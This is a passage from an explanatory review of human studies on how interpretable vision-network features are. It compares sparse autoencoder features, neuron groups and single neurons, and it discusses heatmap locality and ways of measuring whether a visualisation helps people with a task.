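|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking (localizability) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
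| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement. The plausibility scale is narrow, so small differences count for more. ViT-B scored 0.083 above the baseline of 0.19, and SigLIP's margin was about a quarter smaller, at 0.063.

The features depend partly on the sparse autoencoder. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each network from a different random start, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared, compared with 84% for DINOv2. When they counted only the features that reappeared, each network's clicking score changed by at most 3.3 points, and ViT-S and ViT-B still scored higher than the foundation models.

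Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's performance does little to predict how easy its features are to understand. This conclusion is less certain than the comparison with ViT-B, because with only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The correlation between plausibility and skill at outlining objects was −0.77, which could easily be a real trade-off that the study was too small to confirm.

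### Confidence in a name

People scored low on DINOv2 despite their high confidence. This matters because, as Colin and colleagues point out, other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as interpretable.

Confidence was not always misleading, though. ViT-B came second on confidence and did best on most measures, while SigLIP came last on confidence and did badly on everything. Confidence correlated with plausibility at 0.34 and with agreement at 0.30. The researchers show examples of features that people named confidently but implausibly, and of others that people named well but with little confidence.

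For DINOv2, confidence was high but agreement was low, which suggests that people were often sure of different answers. They may not all have been wrong, since one person may write "dog" and another "wet nose" for the same feature. But a researcher working alone would see only one description, and could feel sure of it without knowing that other people disagreed.

### Pointing without naming, and naming without pointing

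Colin and colleagues show examples of features that people could locate but not describe well, and of others that people could describe but not locate. They don't say how common either kind is. The researchers chose to test many features a few times each, which is a sensible way to compare networks but leaves the individual examples uncertain. Each network had 1,677 clicking trials, or between one and three per feature, so one lucky click can make a feature look easy to locate.

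The clicks and the descriptions also came from separate experiments, so when a feature has a high clicking score and poor descriptions, the people who clicked were generally not the people who struggled to describe it. To show that someone can point to where a feature responds without being able to name it, a study would need to ask the same person to do both.

Averages for whole networks suggest that pointing to where a feature responds is related to being able to name it. Clicking scores had a correlation of 0.84 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. These figures depend heavily on individual networks. Without ViT-B, the published medians give a correlation of only about 0.63 between clicking and agreement. CLIP and SigLIP show how people can be better at pointing without being better at naming, since they scored 8.3 points higher when clicking on CLIP's features than on SigLIP's but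 agreed no more about what CLIP's features were. Even this evidence is weak, because the gap in clicking shrinks to 2.1 points when only the features that reappeared in the second sparse autoencoder are counted.

A correlation between networks also doesn't show that a person needs one ability to have the other. People could arrive at the same click in two ways. They may work out from the nine photographs that a feature responds to wheels and then look for a wheel in the new photograph, in which case they can point because they can name the feature. Or they may notice that part of the new photograph resembles the bright parts of the others, without putting the resemblance into words.

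Everyone saw the feature image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the study can't show which of them helped. It would take a comparison between groups with and without the maps to find out. The results are therefore compatible with maps being very useful, and with people getting nearly everything from the photographs. (When earlier participants saw photographs with all but the most exciting patch blurred, they did no better than with ordinary photographs, but their task was different.)

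Other research supports the idea that using a visual category and describing it are separate skills. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, studied groups of images that networks had formed without labels. In one task, people saw examples from a group and chose which of two new images belonged to it. In another, they saw a written description instead of the examples.

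When shown examples, people were right 90% of the time for groups from one method and 72% for groups from another, even though these groups matched ImageNet's categories poorly. These scores fell to 57% and 55%, close to guessing, when the wrong image came from a similar group. People had evidently learned roughly what belonged in each group, but not its finer boundaries. The experiment used whole images, so it didn't test whether people could point to where a feature responds. A group with no ImageNet label may still have an obvious description, such as "puppy lying on grass".

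People who are shown where a neuron responds may still disagree about what to call it. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, showed crowd workers the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked them to summarise those regions in one sentence. Three people described each neuron. Their descriptions of one neuron were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". On a scale where identical sentences score 1, average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks.

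Some of this disagreement is only about wording. For another neuron, the descriptions were "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other". These people had probably noticed much the same thing. Low agreement can therefore make features seem harder to name than they are, especially if no common word fits.

The reverse case, a feature with a clear name but no clear location, is easier to demonstrate. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) describe a feature in a larger version of CLIP that they labelled "Three". It was most active at seemingly arbitrary places in the images. When they traced which parts of each image caused the response, they found three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Someone who understood the feature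 perfectly would still have trouble predicting where its activation map would be bright.

Some features don't respond at any particular place in the image. Many vision transformers keep a list of numbers for each patch, plus a few extra lists that summarise the whole image and have no position in it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds of features in DINOv2 that are active only in these extra lists. They seem to represent properties such as motion blur and lighting, which people can name but can't point to. Colin and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders only on patches, so their study would not have included such features.

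### What counts as the right place

The clicking scores depend on the RISE heatmap to show the true location of a feature, but the heatmap is only an estimate. To check how much this mattered, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, another method that alters parts of an image and measures the effect.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
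| Clicks scored with RISE | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Clicks scored with HSIC | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |

ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, which was not statistically significant with six networks. The researchers say the broad ordering held, which is fair for the top and bottom of the table, but the check gives little support to finer comparisons.

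Scores fell for every network, perhaps because participants had learned about each feature from RISE heatmaps but the researchers scored their clicks against HSIC heatmaps. The brightest area was usually the same in both. When the researchers treated the brightest point of each HSIC heatmap as a click and scored it with RISE, the median score for each network was between 89 and 95. But both methods work by disturbing the image, so they may share some errors.

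Even a perfect attribution map can differ from an activation map. Fel, Wang and colleagues found what they call "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2. One is active almost everywhere in a photograph of a rabbit except on the rabbit, but stops being active if the rabbit is removed. Its activation map covers the background, while an attribution map made by hiding parts of the photograph marks the rabbit.

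If such a feature appeared in the clicking task, participants would see nine photographs with rabbits highlighted, click on the rabbit in the new photograph and score well. In the describing task, they would write "rabbit" and score well again. Nobody would learn that the feature is active everywhere else. This may have happened, because Colin and colleagues selected the three most important features for each photograph, and "Elsewhere" features were among the top three for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats. However, the two teams used different sparse autoencoders, so their features may not match.

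A high localizability score suggests that people can find the part of a photograph that a feature depends on. The activation map is often bright there too, but the study did not test whether people could predict the map.

### Do concentrated responses help?

Colin and colleagues found that people did better with networks whose features respond to small parts of an image, a property they call locality. They measured it with the Hoyer score, which starts from the ratio

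$$r=\frac{\sum_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}},$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the heatmap. For a heatmap of $n$ pixels, the score is

$$H=\frac{\sqrt{n}-r}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$ For a heatmap of four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, because the response is the same everywhere, and (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1. If two pixels are bright and two are dark, the score is 0.59, whether the bright pixels are side by side or in opposite corners.

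The researchers averaged each feature's scores over its nine heatmaps, then averaged the results over all the features in each network. Locality correlated with clicking at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. This may be because people can see what to look at when the bright area is small, but have to guess what its parts have in common when it is diffuse.

DINOv3 fits this explanation, since its training encourages local features and people scored 8.6 points higher on it than on DINOv2. But the two networks differ in other ways. People also tended to do better with networks that grouped things into broad categories much as people do, and six networks are too few to separate this influence from that of local features.

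Because the Hoyer score does not depend on whether bright pixels are next to each other, the researchers also measured how small a file each heatmap could be compressed to. Heatmaps with a few solid patches compress better than scattered ones. Networks with more compressible heatmaps tended to do better on all three measures, but only the correlation with agreement was statistically significant.

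Participants in this study also learned from the heatmaps, the researchers scored clicks against them, and locality is a property of them. If RISE produced clearer heatmaps for one network, that network's scores might improve even if its features were no easier to understand. Of the three measures, the researchers scored only agreement without heatmaps. Its correlation with locality was the weakest of the three, but still strong.

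In their 2023 study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found no such benefit from high contrast in a neuron's activation maps. People's scores also had no meaningful relationship with the share of each map in which the neuron was inactive.

The two studies differ in so many ways that both results could be correct. The most important difference is probably that participants in the 2023 study never saw the maps, whose small bright patches could have shown them where to look. They also chose between whole photographs, so they could be right without knowing which part of a photograph mattered. The clicking task tested whether people could identify that part.

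The earlier study tested single neurons, while the later one tested features from sparse autoencoders. A neuron that responds to cats and cars might have a sharp peak on a cat in one photograph and on a car in another. Its maps would be concentrated, but the neuron would still be hard to understand. If a sparse autoencoder separates cats and cars into different features, a concentrated response is more likely to correspond to one kind of object.

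Zimmermann and colleagues also averaged their measures over a general collection of photographs, most of which would not have excited a given neuron strongly. Colin and colleagues used only the nine photographs that excited each feature most, the same ones participants saw. A neuron's response might peak sharply in those nine but be faint and scattered in other photographs.

A feature can respond to a tiny part of nearly every image or to the whole of a few, so a concentrated response is not necessarily a rare one. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP features that were active more often scored somewhat higher on an automatic measure of clarity, contrary to the common assumption that rarely active features are easier to interpret.

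Finally, the 2023 analysis compared neurons within each network, while the 2026 one compared averages for whole networks. A pattern across networks may not hold within any of them. For example, ViT-B's training might make its features more concentrated and easier to understand than SigLIP's, even if ViT-B's most concentrated features were no easier to understand than its others. Someone looking at a map usually wants to know about one feature in one network, so the comparison within networks is more relevant. Colin and colleagues have clicks and heatmaps for almost 6,000 features, enough to make that comparison, but they report the link with locality only for the six network averages.

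## Are groups of neurons easier to understand than single neurons?

People find groups of neurons somewhat easier to understand than single neurons, at least when researchers illustrate both with photographs. In three experiments, people who saw photographs for a group answered correctly 4 to 9 percentage points more often than people who saw photographs for a single neuron. None of the experiments used feature images, so they don't show whether those are clearer for groups than for single neurons.

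If the superposition hypothesis is right, we would expect groups to be clearer than single neurons, because a suitable combination of neurons can separate features that the pictures for one neuron mix together. But researchers design the methods that find groups to reproduce a layer's activity, not to make the groups easy for people to understand. If dogs' ears and grass appear together in most photographs, one group that covers both may reproduce the activity almost as well as two, and it leaves a group free for another feature.

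Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar argument about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE can meet all the usual technical goals, such as using only a few features at a time and keeping them distinct, without finding anything a person would recognise. They describe the research as inconclusive on whether SAE features are clearer than neurons.

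### Pairing each neuron with a group

The main evidence comes from *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026), by the team that later asked people to click on and describe the features of six vision transformers. The team compared single neurons with groups of neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They took 80 neurons from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet-50 and 11 layers of VGG16, and paired each neuron with a group from the same layer.

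To find the group, the researchers collected the 300 photographs that excited the neuron most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to divide the layer's activity on those photographs into ten groups, and chose the group that was most often the strongest. A random group might have captured only noise. Choosing the group most important to the network's decisions would have biased the comparison towards groups, because the researchers had not selected the neurons for importance.

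Suppose a neuron's top 300 photographs show 180 cats and 120 cars. The factorisation might produce a cat group and a car group, and the cat group would become the neuron's partner. People would probably find the cat group easier to understand than the neuron, but they would also need to look at the car group to understand the whole neuron.

Participants did the forced-choice task from earlier studies. The reference images were nine photographs that strongly excited the neuron or group and nine that it responded to weakly. Each person saw only single neurons or only groups, and answered one question about each of 40. The researchers recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks.

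| Experiment | Network | People analysed | Single neurons | Groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet-50 | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| Second, with matched image categories | ResNet-50 | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| Third, with matched image categories | VGG16 | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 2.6 to 6.8 points in the first experiment, 6.8 to 11.0 in the second and 2.2 to 6.6 in the third. These ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because the statistical tests compared participants and did not account for how the results might differ with another 80 neurons.

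### Matching the image categories

The second experiment dealt with answering by elimination, a shortcut the researchers had noticed in the first. In one trial, the weak photographs showed monkeys, so a participant could answer correctly just by rejecting the new photograph of a monkey.

To prevent this, the researchers looked up the ImageNet categories of the strong photographs and searched the neuron's 400 weakest photographs for nine from the same categories. When they could not find enough, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. This worked for all but one neuron, which they dropped along with its group.

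With the categories matched, the score for neurons fell from 78.8% to 76.2%, while the score for groups rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, and different people took part in each experiment. But the gap between groups and neurons nearly doubled, which suggests that the shortcut had helped people more with neurons than with groups.

The control probably didn't remove the shortcut entirely. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials by hand and judged the control only partly successful. In their later study, they measured how well people could do by elimination on ResNet-50's neurons, but not on these groups, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from people understanding the groups better.

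### Deeper layers and the network's decisions

People did better on groups from deeper layers. The correlation between depth and score was 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For single neurons it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They conclude that the advantage of groups grows with depth. This makes sense if deeper layers mix more features in each neuron, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, particularly for VGG16, where 0.38 and 0.24 are fairly close. A better test would check whether the difference in score between each neuron and its group grows with depth.

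An easily understood group is of little use if it doesn't affect the classifier's decision. The researchers therefore estimated how much each neuron and group mattered to that decision. They multiplied the strength of each one's response by how steeply the class score changed with that response, and averaged the result over the 300 photographs. In ResNet-50, neurons and groups mattered about equally, and in VGG16 groups mattered slightly more. So people did not find groups easier to understand merely because the groups mattered less.

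ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand than VGG16 when people saw groups of neurons, with scores of 85.1% and 81.5%, but people did about equally well on both networks with single neurons. The researchers suspect that ResNet-50 has more superposition, which makes its neurons look harder to understand than its underlying features. To check, they used the Hoyer score to measure how concentrated each group was, where 1 means that the group consists of a single neuron. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet-50's groups were spread over more neurons. This fits the explanation, but two networks are too few to establish it.

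Both networks are also about ten years old, and neither is a vision transformer. Another limitation is that the researchers learned each group from the photographs that most activated a single neuron, whereas someone exploring a network would usually learn groups from a whole layer's activity on a broad collection of photographs. They acknowledge that groups learned from a whole layer need their own test.

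The choice of photographs may also have made the groups look clearer than they are. The researchers chose each group's photographs from the 2,500 that most excited the paired neuron and the 400 that least excited it, out of a full collection of 50,000. A group's strongest photographs therefore usually excited the neuron fairly strongly too, and photographs that excite both may have more in common than photographs chosen for the group alone.

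### Photographs that excite two neurons at once

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) give an example of this effect in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, which presents FALCON, a system that describes neurons in words. In a network called DINO, one neuron responded to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another to rockets and morel mushrooms. The photographs that strongly excited both neurons showed only morels. When the researchers paired the first neuron with a third, the shared photographs showed coral reefs.

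FALCON requires every neuron in a group to exceed a threshold, whereas a weighted combination adds up the neurons' weighted responses. Suppose two neurons respond to a photograph of a fly agaric with 10 and 0, and to a photograph of a morel with 5 and 5. An equally weighted sum is 10 for both photographs, but with a threshold of 4, only the morel meets FALCON's requirement.

To find groups automatically, FALCON lists the neurons that each photograph pushes above the threshold, then collects photographs with the same list. It keeps a group of neurons if more than ten photographs share that list and CLIP rates the photographs as similar enough. This is a sensible way to find clear groups, but it can't show that groups are generally clearer than single neurons, because the last step discards the unclear groups.

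Kalibhat and colleagues tested FALCON's words in two studies with people. In one, participants saw photographs that strongly or weakly excited a neuron and picked the words that fitted only the strong ones. They considered 84% of FALCON's words relevant. In the other, on 115 neurons, participants preferred FALCON's words to those from two earlier systems 86% of the time. Neither study tested whether people understood groups better than single neurons, so that claim is based on the researchers' own inspection of the photographs.

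### Sparse autoencoders as a way of grouping

A sparse autoencoder also produces groups, since each of its features has a recipe that says how much of each neuron it contains. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that SAEs and matrix factorisation are versions of the same problem, because both look for recipes $D$ and amounts $Z$ that come close to reproducing the layer's activity. The main difference is in how they find the amounts. Factorisation searches for them directly, whereas in an SAE a small network learns to calculate them from the activity. One common type does this as follows:

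$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz+b.$$

$x$ is the layer's activity at one position and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Training sets the weights $W$, the recipes $D$ and the offset $b$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest amounts and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features are active at once.

This design makes it practical to learn far more groups, because an SAE can train on a large collection one batch at a time. It can also process a new image in one step, without another search for $Z$. The 2024 comparison had only ten groups for each neuron, while one SAE for CLIP turned a layer of 1,024 neurons into 65,536 features. Only about 20 of those features were active for any one image.

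SAE recipes can also contain negative weights, so a feature can stand for a decrease in a neuron's activity. Colin and colleagues used factorisation partly to avoid this. The neurons they studied never have activations below zero, so a recipe with negative weights could describe a pattern of activity that the layer can't produce.

### What people make of SAE features

People also rate SAE features as clearer than raw neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers mixed displays of features and neurons from every layer of a vision transformer. Without knowing which kind each display showed, they rated 640 per layer as understandable, possibly understandable or not understandable. Because their experience might have biased them, they also recruited 16 students who did not specialise in this kind of research. Both groups found the features clearer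 in every layer.

The displays showed the photographs that activated a feature most strongly, the patches it responded to most, and the classes it was associated with. The patches helped most in early layers, where a feature often responds to a single patch and the whole photograph is little help. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. Clarity therefore did not simply increase with depth, as the 2024 experiments might suggest it would. The ratings did not test whether people could predict a feature's responses.

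In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) showed people two sets of 16 photographs and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each set contained photographs that strongly activated a particular neuron or SAE feature. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of sets, from 71 participants in total.

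The aim was to test the MonoSemanticity score, an automatic measure of how alike the images are that excite a feature. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 55.7%, close to guessing, but it rose to 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. (A table in the appendix gives 100% for these pairs.)

This is good evidence that the score reflects what people see, but only indirect evidence that people find SAE features clearer than neurons. The sets came from both features and neurons, but Pach and colleagues did not report how often people preferred a feature's set to a neuron's. They compared the two using the score instead. Even when an SAE had only as many features as the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored higher than the neurons.

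The score may exaggerate this difference. When the researchers measured similarity with DINOv2, the best and worst neurons in each CLIP layer both scored 0.01, so the score barely distinguished between neurons. This is probably because of how it weights images. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so only the few it responds to affect its score. A raw neuron has a positive or negative value for every image, and the score rescales these values to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image then gets a weight near the middle of that range, so the neuron's score ends up close to the average similarity between any two images. A neuron could therefore score 0.01 even if its top 16 photographs looked quite coherent to a person.

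### When more features do not help

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that larger SAEs aren't always clearer, even if SAEs are clearer than neurons because they separate features that neurons mix. They trained four types of SAE with between 128 and 4,096 features and compared the features with people's labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The bird labels included details such as the pattern on the breast.

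They measured the match between a feature and a label with the $F_1$ score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of photographs that have the label and activate the feature, $FP$ is the number that activate the feature but don't have the label, and $FN$ is the number that have the label but don't activate the feature. A perfect match scores 1.

A large SAE can split one idea over several features. Suppose 100 photographs show a spotted breast, one feature is active for 40 of them, and another is active for a different 40. If neither is active for any other photograph, each scores only 0.57, but together they score 0.89. The researchers therefore let up to three features count together, which consistently gave better matches than single features. So people may sometimes need a group of SAE features to see one familiar idea, just as they may need a group of neurons.

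Larger SAEs are also more likely to match a label by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this correction, one type of SAE matched labels on the bird photographs best with 512 features and another with 256, and larger versions did worse. The other two types did best with 2,048 and 4,096 features. On everyday scenes, matches generally improved or held steady as the SAEs grew.

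A feature can match a label without responding to what the label describes. For example, if birds with spotted breasts usually sit in the same kind of tree, a feature that matches the label "spotted breast" may be responding to the tree. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by using an image-editing model to change one detail of a photograph, such as adding spots to a plain breast, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. They then checked whether the matching features switched on or off as they should.

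For one type of SAE trained on birds, larger versions matched the labels better but responded much less reliably to the edits. On everyday scenes, the response to edits eventually declined with size for three of the four types, while the fourth kept improving up to 2,048 features. The researchers recommend SAEs of moderate size. But no participants judged these features, and a feature that matches none of the labels could still be obvious to a viewer. The results show that a larger SAE doesn't necessarily match familiar ideas better, but they don't establish whether its features are harder to understand.

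### Features that change between training runs

The features can also depend on chance. Fel and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE four times on DINOv2's activity, changing only the random seed, and paired up the most similar features from different runs. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the average similarity was only about 0.5. In one example, the second most important feature for recognising a rabbit had no close counterpart in another run. Older methods such as matrix factorisation gave more consistent results but reproduced the activity less accurately.

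An average of 0.5 could mean that half the features return unchanged and half disappear, or that most return altered. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each of their six vision transformers and found that the amount of change also varies across networks and SAEs.

Fel and colleagues proposed a more stable SAE whose recipes must be weighted averages of real examples of the layer's activity. But in *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that every run of the new SAE in Fel and colleagues' tests started from the same recipes, so the runs' agreement at the end did not show that training leads to the same features. When Brzozowski and Chung used different starting points on a language model, the new SAE's runs ended up about twice as far apart as those of an ordinary SAE.

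Changes between runs may matter less for what a layer represents as a whole than for individual features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examined SAEs trained on text and found that the features that did not reappear in another run still covered, as a group, much the same part of the layer's activity. These features also contributed little to the SAE's reconstruction. If the same is true of images, a second run may divide up the same information differently. That would be reassuring about the SAE but not about the display, which shows one feature at a time. A person could understand a feature well and still be wrong to think of it as one of the network's own basic parts.

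### The size of the advantage

In the three forced-choice experiments, people's accuracy was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher when they were shown a group instead of a neuron, and they made 19% to 37% fewer mistakes. Earlier experiments found a larger improvement, of 9 to 19 points, when people saw photographs instead of feature images. The experiments used different networks and participants, so the comparison is rough, but the kind of picture seems to matter at least as much as whether it illustrates a neuron or a group.

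The advantage in prediction was found for groups made by matrix factorisation, when people saw photographs that activated them strongly and weakly. For SAE features, the evidence is ratings of displays that combined photographs, patches and class names. None of these studies tested whether people understand a group's feature image or activation map better than a single neuron's. In the CoinRun network, feature images for groups were as hard to read as those for single neurons, so switching to groups may not make an unclear feature image clearer. It is more likely to help by giving the viewer a more consistent set of photographs to look at instead.

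## How do you test whether a visualisation is useful for a task?

The most direct test is to give people a task, such as finding out why a classifier makes a certain mistake, and compare people who see the visualisation with people who don't. Researchers have tested heatmaps and synthesised images in roughly this way, and both helped with some tasks but did not help with others. Displays of neurons or neuron groups have rarely been tested this way.

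Testing whether people can predict what excites a neuron doesn't test whether a visualisation helps them with a task such as explaining a classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier tells huskies from wolves by checking for snow in the background. Someone might learn from a set of pictures that one of its neurons responds to pointed ears, and then predict that neuron's response to any new photograph. They still wouldn't know that the classifier relies on snow, because the ear neuron's pictures don't show which other neurons matter.

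### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the explanation do their real job with it. For a system that supports diagnosis, doctors would diagnose patients, or at least do part of a diagnosis. An important comparison is how well people do the same job with an explanation written by another person.

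In a human-grounded evaluation, people who need no special training do a simplified version of the real task. They might predict a system's output from an input and an explanation, or work out which change to the input would change the output. The experiments on neurons are evaluations of this kind. The forced-choice task resembles predicting an output, and the task with covered photographs resembles predicting the effect of a change. Both are simpler still, because people predict the response of one neuron rather than the answer of the whole network.

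In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how few features it uses, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is good.

Tests with real users are the most convincing and the most expensive. The value of a simplified test depends on how well it reflects the real job, and the two can differ in something as basic as the time people spend. An engineer might spend a week on one faulty network, whereas crowd workers in the occlusion study took about four to nine seconds per answer. A display that becomes useful only after long study could do badly in such a test and still help the engineer.

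### Usefulness as a difference

A simple measure of usefulness is the rate of success with the explanation minus the rate of success without it:

$$U=p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}.$$

In the occlusion study, people scored 67% with feature images and 60% without reference images, so the feature images improved scores by 7 percentage points. Comparing the 67% with the 50% expected from guessing would overstate the improvement as 17 points, because people scored 10 points above chance without any reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues give margins of 4 points for the first score and 3 for the second, which combine to a margin of about 5 on the difference, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 points.

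In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) divide the rate with the explanation by the rate without it, instead of subtracting. On this measure, the feature images in the occlusion study would score 67/60 = 1.12, where 1 means no benefit. The ratio makes gains on hard tasks look larger. An improvement from 20% to 27% is also 7 points, but its ratio is 1.35. Differences are easier to interpret, as long as the rate without the explanation is reported alongside them.

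Neither measure counts time. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose one that does:

$$\text{ITR}=\frac{I(\hat{Y}_{H},\hat{Y}_{ML})}{t}.$$

Dividing $I$, the mutual information between people's answers and the model's, by the average answering time $t$ gives a rate in bits per second. Mutual information is how much one set of answers reveals about the other. If a model gives two answers equally often and a person always matches it, $I$ is 1 bit, so the rate is 0.1 bits per second at ten seconds per answer and 0.2 at five. An explanation that halved the answering time without changing accuracy would double this rate, but its usefulness would be zero if measured by subtracting accuracy without the explanation from accuracy with it. In experiments on sorting book descriptions and film reviews, explanations more than doubled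 people's productivity.

### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Scoring people on finding errors in a real network is hard because nobody has a full list of the errors. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting twelve flaws in a ResNet-50, each consisting of a trigger and a wrong label. They did this by retraining the network on photographs, a small fraction of which were altered or mislabelled.

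Four of the triggers are small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Another four are textures that cover the whole photograph, such as elephant skin, which makes it answer "ice cream". The other four are ordinary objects that appear naturally in a photograph, such as a fork, which may make it answer "cicada". The pasted pictures and textures worked at least 82% of the time, and the ordinary objects 31–43% of the time. Accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

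The researchers then tried nine ways of synthesising pictures that might reveal the triggers. The four that made feature images differed in how they built the image, and in whether they visualised the output neuron for the wrong label or ten neurons from the layer before it. To find those ten, the researchers doubled each neuron's activation in turn and kept the ones that raised the wrong label's score the most. A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. For every flaw, they picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

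No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and every method failed on the textures. If people without pictures would have scored 12.5%, the best method improved their score by less than 37.5 percentage points. Nobody tested people without pictures, though, and some of the eight options may have looked likelier than others. The best methods searched for patches that would fool the network when pasted into other photographs. One kind of feature image of the output neuron also did comparatively well, but the kind closest to the 2017 method in *Feature Visualization* did not clearly succeed.

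Pictures of neurons inside the network helped less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons recognise a trigger together, so no single neuron shows it clearly, and that many of the ten neurons had little to do with the trigger. Visualising neurons in groups might solve the first problem, but Casper and colleagues did not test this.

The task was easier than a real audit in some respects. The researchers made pictures for the label they knew to be affected, whereas an auditor would have to go through 1,000 labels without a list of eight candidates. Planted flaws also tend to be unusually strong associations. But the researchers acknowledge that twelve flaws and one style of question are a narrow basis for dismissing a method.

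They also checked 16 attribution methods, without human participants, by measuring how well each map marked a pasted trigger. Most struggled to beat a program that only detects edges. Although this didn't test activation maps, no map of any kind can highlight a trigger that is missing from the available photographs. A synthesised image might still show it.

### Learning how a classifier decides

Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps in 2021 by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people for three scenarios. In the first, a classifier separated huskies from wolves mainly by the background. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-botanists can't tell apart by shape. In the third, people tried to understand why a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

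Each person studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some people saw a heatmap with each photograph they studied, and others saw only the photograph and the answer. Nobody saw heatmaps when making predictions, because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anything about the classifier. Another group studied heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph and had nothing to do with the classifier, to test whether people do better merely because they have something extra to look at.

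*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) later applied the same test to groups of neurons found by non-negative matrix factorisation. People saw pictures of what each group responds to, either alone or with maps of where in the photograph each group responded. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three sessions.

| What people studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
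|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmaps unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| CRAFT, pictures of groups only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, pictures and maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

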